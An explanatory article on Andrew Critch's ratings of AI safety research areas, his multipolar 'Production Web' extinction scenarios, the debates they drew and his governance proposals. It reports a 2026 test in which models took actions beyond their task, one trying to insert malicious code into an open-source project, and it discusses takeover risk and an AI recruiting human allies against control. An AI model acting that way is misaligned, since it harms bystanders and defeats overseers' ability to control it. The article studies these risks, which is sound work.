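# Andrew Critch on AI Safety with Many Humans and Many AI Systems

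## The 2020 post, its terms and its scores for ten research areas

Andrew Critch is a Canadian mathematician and AI researcher who works on the risks that AI could pose to humanity as a whole. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), he rated ten fields of AI research by how much new work in each would help humanity survive the technology. He posted the essay on 19 November on the AI Alignment Forum and its sister site LessWrong, where researchers discuss the dangers of advanced AI. He gave some of his lowest scores to work that many readers there saw as central to the problem, and added a note saying he hoped nobody would take offence.

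Critch finished a doctorate in mathematics at Berkeley in 2013 and then traded stocks by algorithm for a year. From 2015 to 2017 he was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory behind AI risk, and in 2017 he joined the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley. He had already concluded in 2011, after thinking over a talk by the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, that deep learning would probably take off and would then need a great deal of safety work. That led him to co-found the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches methods of reasoning. He writes that by 2020 he had a similar feeling that the safety work itself was about to take off and would create problems that most of the people doing it thought too distant to bother with.

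The post grew out of a report that Critch had spent two years thinking about and writing. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) describes how each of twenty-nine research directions might lower the risk of human extinction and how it might backfire. David Krueger was then at Mila, the Montreal AI institute. The report's central concept is "prepotent" AI, meaning technology that would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has and that even all of humanity acting together could not stop once somebody had deployed it. A system could meet that description without matching human intelligence in every area, for instance by copying itself very fast. Critch and Krueger declined to rank their directions, but Critch did his own ranking five months later, with what he called "essentially zero deference to the judgement of other researchers".

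### Delegation, and how many are involved

Critch and Krueger describe the relation between people and AI as delegation, in which humans who want something done hand the task to one or more AI systems. They preferred this word to "alignment" because it extends more easily to groups of people. It is roughly clear what it means for a single system to be aligned with a single person, but less clear when several people want different things. The term "delegation" also lets them avoid assuming that a machine has a point of view.

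Delegating well takes three human abilities. Comprehension is understanding how a system works and what it will do. Instruction is telling it what to do, whether through code, training data or a typed request. Control is the ability to keep or regain hold of the situation when the first two fail, for example by shutting the system down. The report illustrates all three with a chief executive, Alice, delegating to an employee, Bob. Alice needs some idea of what Bob can do and must be able to explain her wishes in a way he understands. She also needs the power to cancel his building pass and, if necessary, fire him if he starts to behave erratically.

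If Bob stands for the AI system, this is a single/single case. The labels give the number of humans first and the number of AI systems second. If Alice employs a hundred Bobs, the case is single/multi, and a new problem arises even if every Bob is reliable, because any one of them can safely stay home for a day but all hundred cannot do so on the same day. If one Bob answers to a quarrelling board of directors, the case is multi/single. Somebody has to work out what the board as a whole wants, and whether one director may dismiss him or all of them must agree. A town full of companies, each with its own board and its own Bobs, is multi/multi. A director of one company may urgently need to know what another company's Bob is doing, but that company has secrets to protect. The Bobs may also make deals with each other, or get in each other's way, at the expense of townspeople who employ none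 of them.

Counting humans and AI systems takes some judgement. Critch and Krueger say a whole institution can count as a "single human" if it is organised well enough for an AI system to treat it as one person, but they leave open when that condition holds. They count programs as several AI systems when each runs on its own real or virtual hardware, with a lot of communication within each unit and relatively little between units.

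They also expect single/single cases to turn into multi/multi ones quickly, a claim they call the multiplicity thesis. Once one person can hand important work to one powerful system, more people will become involved, because outsiders will want a share in controlling it and its makers may disagree about how to use it. The number of systems will grow too, because the makers can earn money by selling copies and rival groups that see what the system can do will try to build their own. These are all ordinary commercial or political behaviours, so the forecast is fairly safe. The thesis does not by itself show that having many people and systems would be dangerous, but Critch thinks it would be. In an interview about the report with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, he said the most likely source of existential risk was the side effects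 of competition among many AI systems and their owners.

### Five terms that Critch wants to keep apart

Critch uses "AI existential safety" to mean keeping AI from exposing humanity to dangers that matter morally at least as much as human extinction. This definition is slightly broader than the one in ARCHES, which he and Krueger limited to extinction because people can more easily agree on what it is. "AI safety" means getting AI systems to avoid risks of any size, so it covers self-driving cars as well as machines far more capable than people.

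AI alignment means getting an AI system to try to do what a person or institution wants (intent alignment) or to succeed in doing it (impact alignment). If a travel program tries to book the trip its user wants but misreads the calendar and books the wrong day, it is intent aligned but, on that occasion, not impact aligned.

Critch uses "AI ethics" for the study of principles that AI developers and systems should follow, and "AI governance" for the work of identifying and enforcing norms for them. He finds that arguments about ethics often drift towards edge cases on which people disagree. He thinks people working on governance put more of their effort into enforcing what most can accept.

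Some people use "alignment" more broadly, for the whole project of making AI turn out well for humanity. Critch had come close to this in ARCHES, which includes humanity as a whole among the things a system might be aligned with. In the post he argues that the broad sense will not last, because technical researchers have used the narrow one since Daniel Shapiro and Ross Shachter brought the term into AI in 2002, and because in democracies the broad aim already falls under AI governance. He suggests "humanitarian AI governance" as a name for the broad aim.

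Critch separates existential safety, safety and alignment partly because he thinks using the broader terms as code for preventing extinction will fail. If "AI safety" is the code, that meaning will be lost once large numbers of engineers use the phrase for cars. Using "alignment" instead will annoy both those who want to discuss extinction and those who want to discuss making a program do as its user asks. He also argues that better alignment does not automatically make humanity safer, and that people who use one word for both will find it harder to notice when a solution to alignment creates a problem for humanity's safety.

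A reader can accept these terms without accepting the scores. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, was the post's most persistent critic, but he wrote in the comments that he strongly agreed with having separate terms and generally liked the definitions.

### The scores

Critch gives each field marks out of ten on three measures. Helpfulness is his estimate of how much new work in the field would help existential safety, given its likely uses. He does not assume that users will care about safety, so a field gets a lower mark if its results would mostly speed up risky products. Educational value is what a researcher who already cares about existential risk would gain by learning the subject. Neglect compares a field's technical progress with the progress Critch thinks necessary, regardless of how much excitement the field attracts. A high mark means much remains to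 be done. He scored neglect for 2015 and 2020 and forecast it for 2030.

The setting in the table is the simplest combination of humans and AI systems to which a field applies. Critch adds "zero" to the labels from ARCHES, for research that can proceed without a human in the setting.

| Research area | What researchers try to do | Setting | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2015, 2020, 2030 |
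|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Keep systems reliable when conditions differ from those in training | Zero/single | 1 | 4 | 5, 3, 1 |
| Agent foundations | Work out the basic theory of agents and their decisions | Zero/single | 3 | 8 | 9, 8, 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Train several AI agents by reward while they interact | Zero/multi | 2 | 6 | 5, 4, 0 |
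| Preference learning | Capture what people want in a form that can guide a machine | Single/single | 1 | 4 | 5, 1, 0 |
| Side-effect minimization | Keep systems from doing unintended harm in the course of a task | Single/single | 4 | 4 | 6, 5, 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | Design the ways in which people and machines deal with each other | Single/single | 6 | 7 | 5, 4, 3 |
| Interpretability in machine learning | Make a system's reasoning legible to people | Single/single | 8 | 6 | 8, 6, 2 |
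| Fairness in machine learning | Make automated decisions fair, under various definitions of fairness | Multi/single | 6 | 5 | 7, 3, 2 |
| Computational social choice | Turn the preferences or behaviour of individuals into group decisions | Multi/single | 7 | 7 | 7, 5, 4 |
| Accountability in machine learning | Make it easier to hold people and institutions responsible for what systems do | Multi/multi | 8 | 3 | 8, 7, 5 |

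Critch calls these numbers "entirely subjective". He used no formula, gave no ranges and consulted no second rater, so the difference between a 7 and an 8 means very little. But the gap between preference learning at 1 and interpretability at 8 reflects a real difference in how much good he thinks a career in each would do. It rests on his view that companies will fund preference learning anyway and use it to release powerful systems sooner.

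Although the post is concerned with many humans and many AI systems, accountability is the only field it classes as multi/multi. Computational social choice also gets a high mark but counts as multi/single. Critch values it because he expects a society full of AI to move too fast for people to monitor. Interpretability, which ties with accountability for the top mark, counts as single/single. The labels are a little misleading here because they are based on where a field starts. Interpretability begins with one person looking into one system, yet Critch suspects its most important use will be to let rival institutions and nations see enough of each other's AI to cooperate.

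Helpfulness scores roughly rise with the number of humans in the setting. The three fields with no human average 2, the four with one human average 4.75, and the three with many average 7. Scores don't rise in the same way with the number of AI systems. None of the ten fields falls under single/multi. Multi-agent reinforcement learning, the only field besides accountability whose setting has several AI systems, gets a 2 because Critch expects companies to use it mainly for deploying fleets of fast-moving machines. Even research on getting such agents to cooperate worries him a little, because they might cooperate with each other and leave people out. Human-robot interaction gets a 6 because it makes researchers think often about real people, including their wishes and weaknesses, and Critch would like most of the AI profession to move into it for that reason.

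An area's scores for helpfulness and educational value often differ, and Critch never combines them. Multi-agent reinforcement learning gets a 6 for educational value because a researcher who trains several agents together sees first-hand how hard it is to make them behave well. Agent foundations has the highest educational score in the table but only a 3 for helpfulness, since a deep theory of decisions could help a manipulative advertiser as much as a safety engineer. Critch worked in this field at MIRI, and he lists two of his own papers among its good examples, with a note declaring the conflict of interest. Accountability gets an 8 for helpfulness but a 3 for educational value, because so little technical work existed in 2020 that there was not much to learn from it. Critch hoped the low score would not discourage people from contributing.

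The neglect scores fall over time for every area. Critch forecast that the scores for preference learning and multi-agent reinforcement learning would reach zero by 2030, and that the score for interpretability would drop from 6 to 2 as companies found that they needed it to develop products. He expected the score for agent foundations to barely change. He measured neglect somewhat differently for human-robot interaction, comparing the field with his hope that the whole profession would switch to it. He says each of its three scores would have been one point lower if he had used the field's actual size.

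### How readers received it

The post did well on LessWrong, with 205 points and 37 comments as shown on GreaterWrong (2020), an alternative interface to the site. Raemon, one of LessWrong's moderators, selected it for the site's curated list. He praised its thoroughness and its attempt at a framework for comparing fields, but said he had not yet decided which of its points he endorsed. In the site's later review of the best posts of 2020, Ben Pace wrote that he did not really share Critch's perspective but was glad to have engaged with it. Raemon gave the post a high vote, though he was still not sure he agreed with it, and asked other senior researchers to set out their own views in the same way.

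He also criticized the table because its single helpfulness score cannot distinguish a field that does little for existential safety from one that could do a lot of good and a lot of harm. The score of 3 for agent foundations had surprised him until he read Critch's reasons. Critch thinks that well-aimed work in that field could be "extremely helpful", but that the same understanding could damage society if other people used it.

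## Why AI systems that serve their users could still endanger everyone

Critch gives preference learning and out-of-distribution robustness only 1 out of 10 for helpfulness because he expects companies to pay for both anyway. Products don't sell if they fail to do what customers want or break down when conditions change. He therefore thinks industry will deliver single/single alignment, and that outside researchers who contribute will mostly speed up the release of powerful systems, leaving governments less time to agree on treaties about their use. The dangers he considers hardest to remove, which arise from interactions among many people and many systems, will remain.

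Critch's argument fails if companies do not deliver the alignment he expects. It also fails if extra alignment makes systems safer as well as getting them released sooner, or if well-aligned systems can settle their conflicts without help. Critch's readers raised all three objections.

Critch considered two ways alignment research might protect humanity. It could serve as a metaphor for steering the global effects of AI, or somebody could use aligned systems to make the world safer by force, which he thought too close to taking over the world. Christiano replied that this left out the ordinary reason for the research, which is that AI systems far more competent than people may try to do things nobody wants, and developers who can control what their systems try to do are less likely to build such a system. He also opposed taking over the world to make it safer, but pointed out that aligned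 systems could do more modest things, such as helping people negotiate agreements.

### Does better alignment only bring release forward?

Christiano suspected that Critch was assuming that companies release a system as soon as its reliability reaches a fixed level. In that case, better research would change only the release date. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed, and release a system when it is good enough overall.

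As an invented example, suppose a system starts with 50 points out of 100 for both reliability and speed, and gains 10 points a year on each. Extra alignment research raises the yearly gain in reliability to 15 points.

| Case | Months until release | Reliability at release |
|---|---|---|
| No extra research, under either rule | 30 | 75 |
| Extra research; company waits for a reliability of 75 | 20 | 75 |
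| Extra research; company waits for reliability and speed to total 150 | 24 | 80 |

Both rules lead to earlier release, but under Christiano's the public also gets a safer system. Critch confirmed that he meant the fixed level. He thought reliability dominates real deployment decisions so much that treating it as the only factor is roughly correct. Neither offered data on how companies decide, and Critch later said that non-disclosure agreements cover much of the relevant information.

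Even if companies have strong incentives to align their AI systems, as Critch argues, they may not align them well enough. The commenter Nisan argued that companies will have an incentive to release systems with "slipshod alignment", which might do things that no one wants. Nisan would have accepted Critch's claim if any product that passed internal review and did not bring immediate lawsuits were aligned well enough not to end the world. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, agreed with Critch that existing incentives are strong. He still put the risk of an existentially bad alignment failure at 10% if nobody worked specifically on preventing one, but he was more optimistic than Critch that ordinary governance would handle the remaining problems.

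Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, described the stakes by comparing the speed of AI progress with progress on two kinds of alignment. "Atomic" alignment aligns one AI system with one user, and "social" alignment aligns all AI systems collectively with society. If atomic alignment falls behind, powerful AI serves nobody and the future contains almost nothing that people value. If only social alignment falls behind, a small elite gains absolute power and abuses it, or factions go to war. If both keep up, AI benefits everyone. Which kind deserves more work depends on how hard each is, how fast each will advance by default, whether social alignment needs atomic alignment first, and how bad the second outcome would be for people outside the elite. Kosoy was not convinced that the answers favour Critch.

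Christiano doubted that outcome B was Critch's real worry. He guessed that Critch feared a future in which no one gets what they want, not even the people whose systems are aligned. Critch's next post confirmed the guess.

### Small risks, repeated a million times

Critch is concerned partly about scale. He lists six kinds of event that could each happen at least a million times, including a person handing a task to an AI system, an AI system upgrading another, two AI systems interacting, and an hour passing in which AI has more control over the Earth than people do (a million such hours is about 114 years). If a single failure could cause extinction, then to be just 55% confident that a million events will all be safe, one must be about 99.99994% confident in each, because 0.9999994 raised to the millionth power is roughly 0.55.

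Multiplying the probabilities this way assumes that the operations are independent, but AI systems often share causes of failure. If a thousand different systems each perform a thousand operations, and each system's operations all succeed or all fail together, the required confidence per operation falls to about 99.94%. If one common flaw determines whether all million operations succeed or fail, 55% is enough. The widespread use of copies of a few models therefore lowers the required confidence below Critch's figure, but one undetected flaw could then affect systems everywhere at once.

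The calculation applies to lone systems as well as groups, so it does not by itself favour research on interactions. It even somewhat weakens the case for giving robustness a low score. Critch asks how anyone could know that an operation is safe to perform a million times when it has only been safe a thousand times in a controlled setting, and the setting keeps changing. Christiano pointed out that robustness researchers are trying to answer roughly this question.

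Critch's case for focusing on interactions rests more on externalities, which are harms to people a system doesn't serve. He thinks these are harder to detect and avoid than accidents, in which a system botches its user's task. Externalities are hardest to avoid when several systems cause them by interacting, because courts find it easier to define and punish a harm that has one responsible party. Two systems with different aims also complicate each other's surroundings, so their designers have less attention for bystanders. Critch gave research on side effects a score of only 4 because it had mostly dealt with accidents.

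### The Production Web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Critch told several stories in which humanity dies out although no single person or machine causes it. A robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP, is one that many agents carry out together and that continues no matter which of them performs each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep walking and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to go somewhere else than to keep one member away.

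The main story, the Production Web, begins with software that studies a company's finances and staff relations and recommends better decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their work, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies negotiate and deliver fastest, so they increasingly trade with each other. Eventually the ones in materials, property, construction and utilities, together with robotic factories, can meet all of each other's needs. They retire their human workers on generous terms. Banks are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators can no longer trace their transactions. Goods become so cheap that nobody can make a legal case that the companies are harming consumers.

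Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or merely keep them content. By the time humanity is sure something has gone wrong, it depends on the companies for its basic needs and cannot shut down their well-defended facilities. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out, and people die.

Critch then changes the details. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate and keep up, but countries with strict rules lose business to countries with loose ones until they relax theirs. In a fast version, automated organisations trading in a new digital currency begin covering the Earth with factories after about a year. Every version ends the same way because competitive pressure to produce, which Critch compares to a control loop, keeps pushing the world in one direction. He thinks it is valuable, and arguably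 necessary, both to give every system a strong preference against human extinction and to reduce the pressure and create more cooperative ways for companies to deal with each other.

He also applies the idea to war. In his example, two countries each build a system to detect attacks and promise total retaliation. One system malfunctions, and the retaliation kills everyone, whether a machine or a person gives the final order. More accurate detectors would help, and so would ending the use of threats to deter threats.

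Critch wrote all the versions himself, so their shared ending shows what a robust process could look like but isn't evidence that one exists. A LessWrong reviewer had assigned the post to everyone they had mentored on alignment, but thought its weakest assumption was that the economy reliably makes the most efficient change. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can turn against automation.

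### Would aligned chief executives stop it?

Christiano did not see why companies aligned with their shareholders would starve them. He argued that an aligned AI chief executive could build and invest as fast as its rivals and still use the proceeds as the shareholders wished. If it saw disaster coming, it could explain the danger to the board. Kosoy also read the story as ordinary single/single misalignment. She added that if aligned systems were bad at cooperating, people could ask them to design systems that were better at it. She also argued that such systems would have reason to make themselves more cooperative if they thought their rivals might do the same.

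Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, extended the objection to governments. Honest AI advisers would warn the leaders of the major powers that unregulated competition was about to kill them. There are few enough of these leaders to strike a bargain, and they have the power to impose it on companies.

Critch replied that Christiano was treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks, when it is a matter of degree. Even a near-perfect score of 0.9999, multiplied by itself a million times, is practically zero. The calculation again assumes that failures are independent, and also that nobody corrects one mistake before the next. His account of the boardroom is more persuasive. At first the AI chief executive meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to act without them.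 It warns that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, and antitrust law may discourage them from trying.

To Christiano, a system that keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting away from what they really want is a central example of misalignment. The two men were partly arguing about what that word means, but they also disagreed about what a new researcher should work on. Another commenter suggested that this depends on how much effort the meetings take. If a small team can check the system in a couple of days, the problem is mainly competition. If checking takes a large share of the effort that went into training the system, the company lacks good enough alignment methods.

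Critch and Christiano also disagreed about how strong the competition would be. Christiano argued that caring for people costs very little. He said someone who saved 95% of their income in a world that saved 99% would lose about half their share of the world's wealth by the time the economy had grown ten-thousandfold. (If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the saving rate, the loss is nearer a third.) Critch thought small advantages would add up. A subculture devoted to efficiency might take hold in one country, and its rivals might copy it to keep up, with each change too small to alarm a regulator. Christiano asked why that subculture would gain influence faster than people who cared about human welfare and also invested. Critch answered that production-minded parts of rival companies would cooperate especially well with each other, but he never gave an example that satisfied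 Christiano.

Christiano also accused Critch of contradicting himself. Critch had said that reliability dominates deployment decisions, yet the boards in his story choose faster systems over more reliable ones. Critch answered that companies do wait for reliability, but only enough to give a system's owners a competitive advantage, which is much less than a world economy would need to keep humanity alive.

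That removes the contradiction but weakens the case against alignment research. If companies align their AI systems only as far as competition rewards, they will not pay for the further alignment that would make an AI chief executive resist its board's short-sighted orders, so someone else would have to develop it. Critch accepted that, for any given release date, better alignment is good and complements better cooperation. He suggested that the next researcher who cared about extinction should work on cooperation, but he was not asking Christiano to change fields.

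### Critch's estimates since 2021

In the 2021 exchange, Critch put the chance of a "race to the bottom" this century at 10% or more. By this he meant that two or more cultures gradually give up control over their technology until humanity dies out against its will. He put the chance of a world takeover from a single centre of power at about 3% at most. Both numbers were well below his estimates from three years earlier, because computer scientists had begun to discuss harmful outcomes and governments had begun to press for regulation.

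By October 2024 he was far more pessimistic, giving humanity an 85% chance of dying out by 2050. He attributed 35 percentage points of this to losing control of one of the first AI systems with general human-level abilities. He attributed the other 50 to what he called "industrial dehumanization", in which people keep control at first and then gradually hand the economy to machines. So even if humanity survived the first danger, he thought it had roughly a 77% chance of dying out from the second. The categories differ from those of 2021, but loss of control had become a much larger part of his worry. These estimates are his personal judgements, and he did not derive them from a model.

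The later scenario also has a new cause, which is that some people accept the outcome. In the Production Web, nobody wants it. In 2024 Critch expected between 1% and 10% of people to accept the replacement of humanity by machines, an attitude he calls successionism, and to gain power as the economy automates. This partly answers Christiano's question about aligned chief executives, because an AI system could obey its owner perfectly and still help to end humanity if the owner did not mind. Critch bases his estimate on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, from which he guessed that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps 10%, feel this way. As a remedy, he proposes strengthening industries that exist to serve people, and he had gone into healthcare technology himself.

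Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, classify the ways AI could be involved in killing all or almost all people. They sort these by whether anyone intended the killing and, if so, whether the intent came from states, other institutions, individuals or AI itself. Their story of unintended killing resembles the Production Web, except that robots also win legal rights. By 2030, robots in the story earn wages and outnumber people as voters. Solar panels then replace farms because they pay better, and most of the remaining humans starve. Critch and Tsimerman give no probabilities and propose no solutions, so the taxonomy does not show which danger deserves the most work.

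### Evidence for and against the argument

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) later reached a similar conclusion in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, politics and culture in small steps, without a sudden breakthrough or a hostile AI. They reason from current trends and incentives, and they call for more data. *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique from August 2026, finds that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The Production Web story depends on much the same assumption, since nothing in it halts the spread of automation.

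The narrower claim that alignment and cooperation are separate problems has firmer support. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024), Sourbut, Hammond and Wood study games in which each person hands decisions to one AI agent. They prove an upper limit on how much worse off people end up than they could have been. The limit depends on how badly the agents cooperate, how far each agent's preferences differ from those of the person it acts for, and how unevenly the agents' cooperation weighs different people's interests.

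A hunting game shows why alignment alone is not enough. Two groups each score 2 if both gather fruit and 10 if both hunt a mammoth, but only 1 each if one group hunts alone. Perfectly obedient robots could still gather fruit every day, because neither group gains by hunting unless the other hunts too. The three problems can occur in any combination, and a good result is guaranteed only when all three are small. Simulated games illustrate these limits, but the players were mathematical agents with known preferences. Neither the proof nor the simulations settle Kosoy's objection that capable, aligned systems might learn to cooperate on their own.

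Events in 2026 are stronger evidence against Critch's assumption that companies will deliver single/single alignment. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, giving them internet access and switching off the filters against misuse. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* that models took 19 actions outside the task in 10 of the runs. Constellation Research attributed 17 of those actions to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, a model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project.

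iTnews reported that the developer refused the code and that the institute found no resulting harm. The institute said the test did not reflect how customers use Mythos 5. It is adding real-time monitoring and finer network controls to future tests, and it has scanned about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour. The models targeted bystanders, so the incident also illustrates the externalities that concern Critch. Serious cases seem to be rare. Anthropic found four other incidents, all in evaluations built by one partner that had connected Claude to the internet by mistake. A search that included a closer review of 9.2 million transcripts found no others as severe.

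Critch's forecasts of neglect look doubtful. He predicted that by 2030 preference learning would score 0 for neglect and robustness 1. Companies have invested in preference learning, and training from human feedback became a standard method. But in November 2026 Christiano, who helped invent that method, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of an AI takeover in the next year was nearer 10% than 1%. He also thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, as Patel (2026) writes in *Paul Christiano*. The forecast of 0 for multi-agent reinforcement learning is harder to check, but it seems hard to reconcile with Critch's belief in 2024 that an economy crowded with machines would probably cause human extinction if nothing else did.

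Christiano's numbers are judgements too, and he gave them as a private citizen shortly after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In a lecture in Toronto that month, he put the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, according to Wells (2026) in *Driverless*. Yet rivalry among people matters a lot in his account. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that he said an AI system resisting control could recruit human allies and "play off humans with conflicting goals". He also wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models from theft. Otherwise, he told Patel, China could steal a superintelligent system, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw it going wrong. In 2021 he told Critch that competition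 would be too weak to matter unless single/single alignment turned out to be hard, and he now fears that it is hard.

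## Governance demands and the accountability of AI companies

If companies make their AI systems only as safe as competition rewards, someone else has to require more safety. Critch thinks the most important thing a computer scientist can do for existential safety is to make such requirements feasible. He uses the term "governance demand" for social or political pressure on AI technology to produce or avoid some effect on society. His examples range from "AI technology should be fair" to "AI technology should not lead to human extinction". Unlike a consumer demand, which comes from customers, a governance demand can come from anyone. For example, Critch saw Twitter's policy on civic integrity as a response to pressure from its employees and from society.

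### From a demand to a standard

Researchers first anticipate a demand likely to arise in the next 10 to 30 years. They then publish methods that companies could use to meet it. Critch calls this legitimizing the demand, because legislators and professional bodies seldom adopt a standard that looks technically impossible. Finally, companies fulfil the demand, and each one that does makes it harder for the rest to call the demand unreasonable. A company can more easily dismiss a demand when the necessary methods are ten years away than when they are one year away.

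Rohin Shah gave the example, in the comments, of a demand that chatbots not deceive people into thinking they are human. A researcher who anticipated this demand could ask people to mark misleading replies, train a chatbot to avoid them, and publish how often it still failed with unfamiliar users. If a company later told a legislator that nobody could control such replies, the legislator could point to the results. Once one company had adopted the method, a law or professional code could hold the others to the same standard. The European Union's AI Act (2024) contains a modest rule of this kind, which requires companies to design systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious.

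Critch adds that researchers should not exaggerate how complete their solutions are, even if exaggerating would make a demand look more legitimate, because people would then stop trusting such demonstrations. If the chatbot still misled one user in fifty, the researcher would have to say so.

Shah's example also counts against some of Critch's scores. Teaching a system which replies are deceptive is very close to preference learning, and making sure it behaves well with new users is a robustness problem. Critch gave both fields 1 out of 10. Shah expected most governance demands to be vague phrases that researchers would have to turn into training signals, so he thought these two fields offered one of the best ways to fulfil them. Nisan similarly argued that better alignment techniques could legitimize the demand that companies not sell products that do things nobody wants.

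The commenter William_S thought research on fairness and computational social choice would also need preference learning, but could accept that companies would develop it anyway. This is Critch's best defence, because his low scores are compatible with rules that depend on preference learning as long as companies develop it without help. The incidents of 2026 make that assumption less safe than it looked in 2020.

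William_S also asked for more detailed examples of future demands that a lack of research would delay. The request was reasonable because Critch's theory has little practical value if the main obstacle to a rule is political.

### Treating algorithms like pathogens

Two of the five points in Critch's case for accountability research concern companies. He argued that in 2020, a technology company with enough data and computing power could build almost any algorithm in its own laboratory, including a misaligned superintelligence or a powerful tool for controlling people's behaviour. Virtually no public regulation governed how the company handled the result. Critch called such companies "black boxes" to the rest of society.

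He also thought that society should become less permissive, and he compared AI companies with pharmaceutical companies that handle pathogens. Most companies may not knowingly develop synthetic viruses. Those that want to must first show that they can handle them safely, then follow standard safety protocols and let outside auditors check their compliance. No regulator would accept a drug company's promise that it did not plan to release its virus and would make up its own safety rules, but Critch thought the public was accepting roughly this from AI companies.

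Critch's other three points concern researchers. Many were already uneasy about machine-learning systems that even their makers could not understand, and had begun to hold conferences on accountability. He hoped that those studying accountability would notice that the companies were opaque too, and would help employees and regulators decide who should answer to whom. Even if they did not, their methods could be useful in an economy full of AI services. For example, automated monitors could look for harm that many services cause together, such as extreme pollution.

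The comparison with pathogens is strongest for accidents and theft, which are dangers whether or not anyone plans to release the product. It is weaker for licensing, because a regulator can list dangerous viruses, but developers often cannot tell what a general-purpose model can do until they have trained it.

Koen Holtman, who had worked for a medical equipment maker, accepted Critch's aim but doubted that it required new AI research. Makers of medical devices, including those that contain AI, must document every step of development and quality assurance. A regulator can audit the records and keep the product off the market if the process is not good enough. Holtman argued that governments could immediately apply the same measures to other powerful AI systems. He therefore gave interpretability, fairness and accountability research lower priority than problems without such an alternative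 to new research, including corrigibility, which means getting an AI system to accept correction.

A story in a later paper, *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), illustrates how a paper trail might not be enough. Critch and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell imagine a company called X-corp whose automated testing system learns to win users by making them create problems for each other that only X-corp can solve. An employee arranges an outside audit, but the auditors cannot understand the system. No law requires X-corp to make it intelligible, and opponents of the audit say no technology could. The auditors find no fault, and X-corp continues as before.

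This is the kind of example William_S wanted, since better interpretability methods would remove the opponents' excuse. It does not refute Holtman, though, because a regulator with the power to block products could keep X-corp's system off the market until X-corp proved it harmless. But if nobody can interpret such systems, a strict regulator has to block many harmless products along with the dangerous ones. Research would let the regulator approve more of the harmless ones, which would make strict rules easier to pass.

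### Interpretability and agreements between rivals

Critch distinguishes transparency, explainability and interpretability, which people often confuse. A system is transparent if people can easily observe its internal state, and explainable if somebody can produce a useful account of its reasoning afterwards. It is interpretable if its structure is clear enough that observing it already explains what the system does. He credits this stricter idea of interpretability to the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin.

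He gives the field 8 out of 10 partly because it helps developers avoid misjudging what they have built, and helps outsiders object to a system's principles before it does serious harm. It could also help rivals cooperate, which he suspects is its most important use. For example, two countries might both be safer if neither let AI systems launch attacks. If neither can look inside the other's systems, each has to rely on a promise the other could secretly break. If they can inspect each other's systems, each can make its own restraint depend on what it finds.

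Critch had proved a mathematical version of this in 2019. Two programs play a game once, and each would gain by cheating. If each can read the other's code and cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will, both can end up cooperating. Mutual inspection can therefore replace trust in principle, but proving things about a short program is much easier than proving them about a large neural network. Real inspectors would also need to know that the system they were shown was the one in use.

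Several large AI companies have built interpretability teams, as Critch expected when he forecast that the field's neglect score would fall to 2 by 2030. But the score depends on need as well as progress, and the need has grown. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who say that the gap between AI's power and human control is widening dangerously fast. Critch's forecast for interpretability therefore looks optimistic. His forecast for accountability, a fall from 7 to 5, was more cautious and is easier to believe. New laws do not directly lower the accountability score, because it counts only technical progress.

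### Which demands deserve support

Critch praised the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data, as "a very good step". He knew it was far from perfect, but thought legislators could now improve it without first arguing about whether to regulate companies' use of data at all. He also thought data laws would not be enough, because a company could build something powerful with computing alone. DeepMind's program AlphaZero, for example, had reached superhuman strength at board games by playing against itself.

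The AI safety researcher Daniel Filan objected that Critch wrote as if demands for accountability were good by default. He argued that many are unjust and do little for existential safety. Established companies can "capture" a regulator, so that the rules are lenient for them and strict for newcomers. Voters and officials may also regulate activities they don't understand. Filan expected most people to agree that this had happened with either abortion in many conservative US states or guns in many liberal ones.

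Filan also rejected Critch's claim that GDPR had strengthened humanity's bargaining position, at least in Europe. He argued that the European Union is not the same as the people of Europe. A company's board represents some interests of one group and EU regulation represents other interests of another, so the law changed who controlled companies. Filan wanted more attention to whether that change was good. He did think that giving more people a say over AI companies would probably help existential safety, because nearly everyone wants humanity to survive and outsiders may judge the danger with less bias.

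Critch replied that he valued GDPR because it had started a process in which governments decide what companies may design their systems to reason about, especially about people, not because it was a typical governance demand. Later rules could stop systems from using personal data to deceive or manipulate. He defended fairness research in the same way, adding that people fight less when things are fairer. He still disagreed with Filan's analysis but accepted the conclusion that researchers should support only legitimate demands and should not assume that most demands are legitimate.

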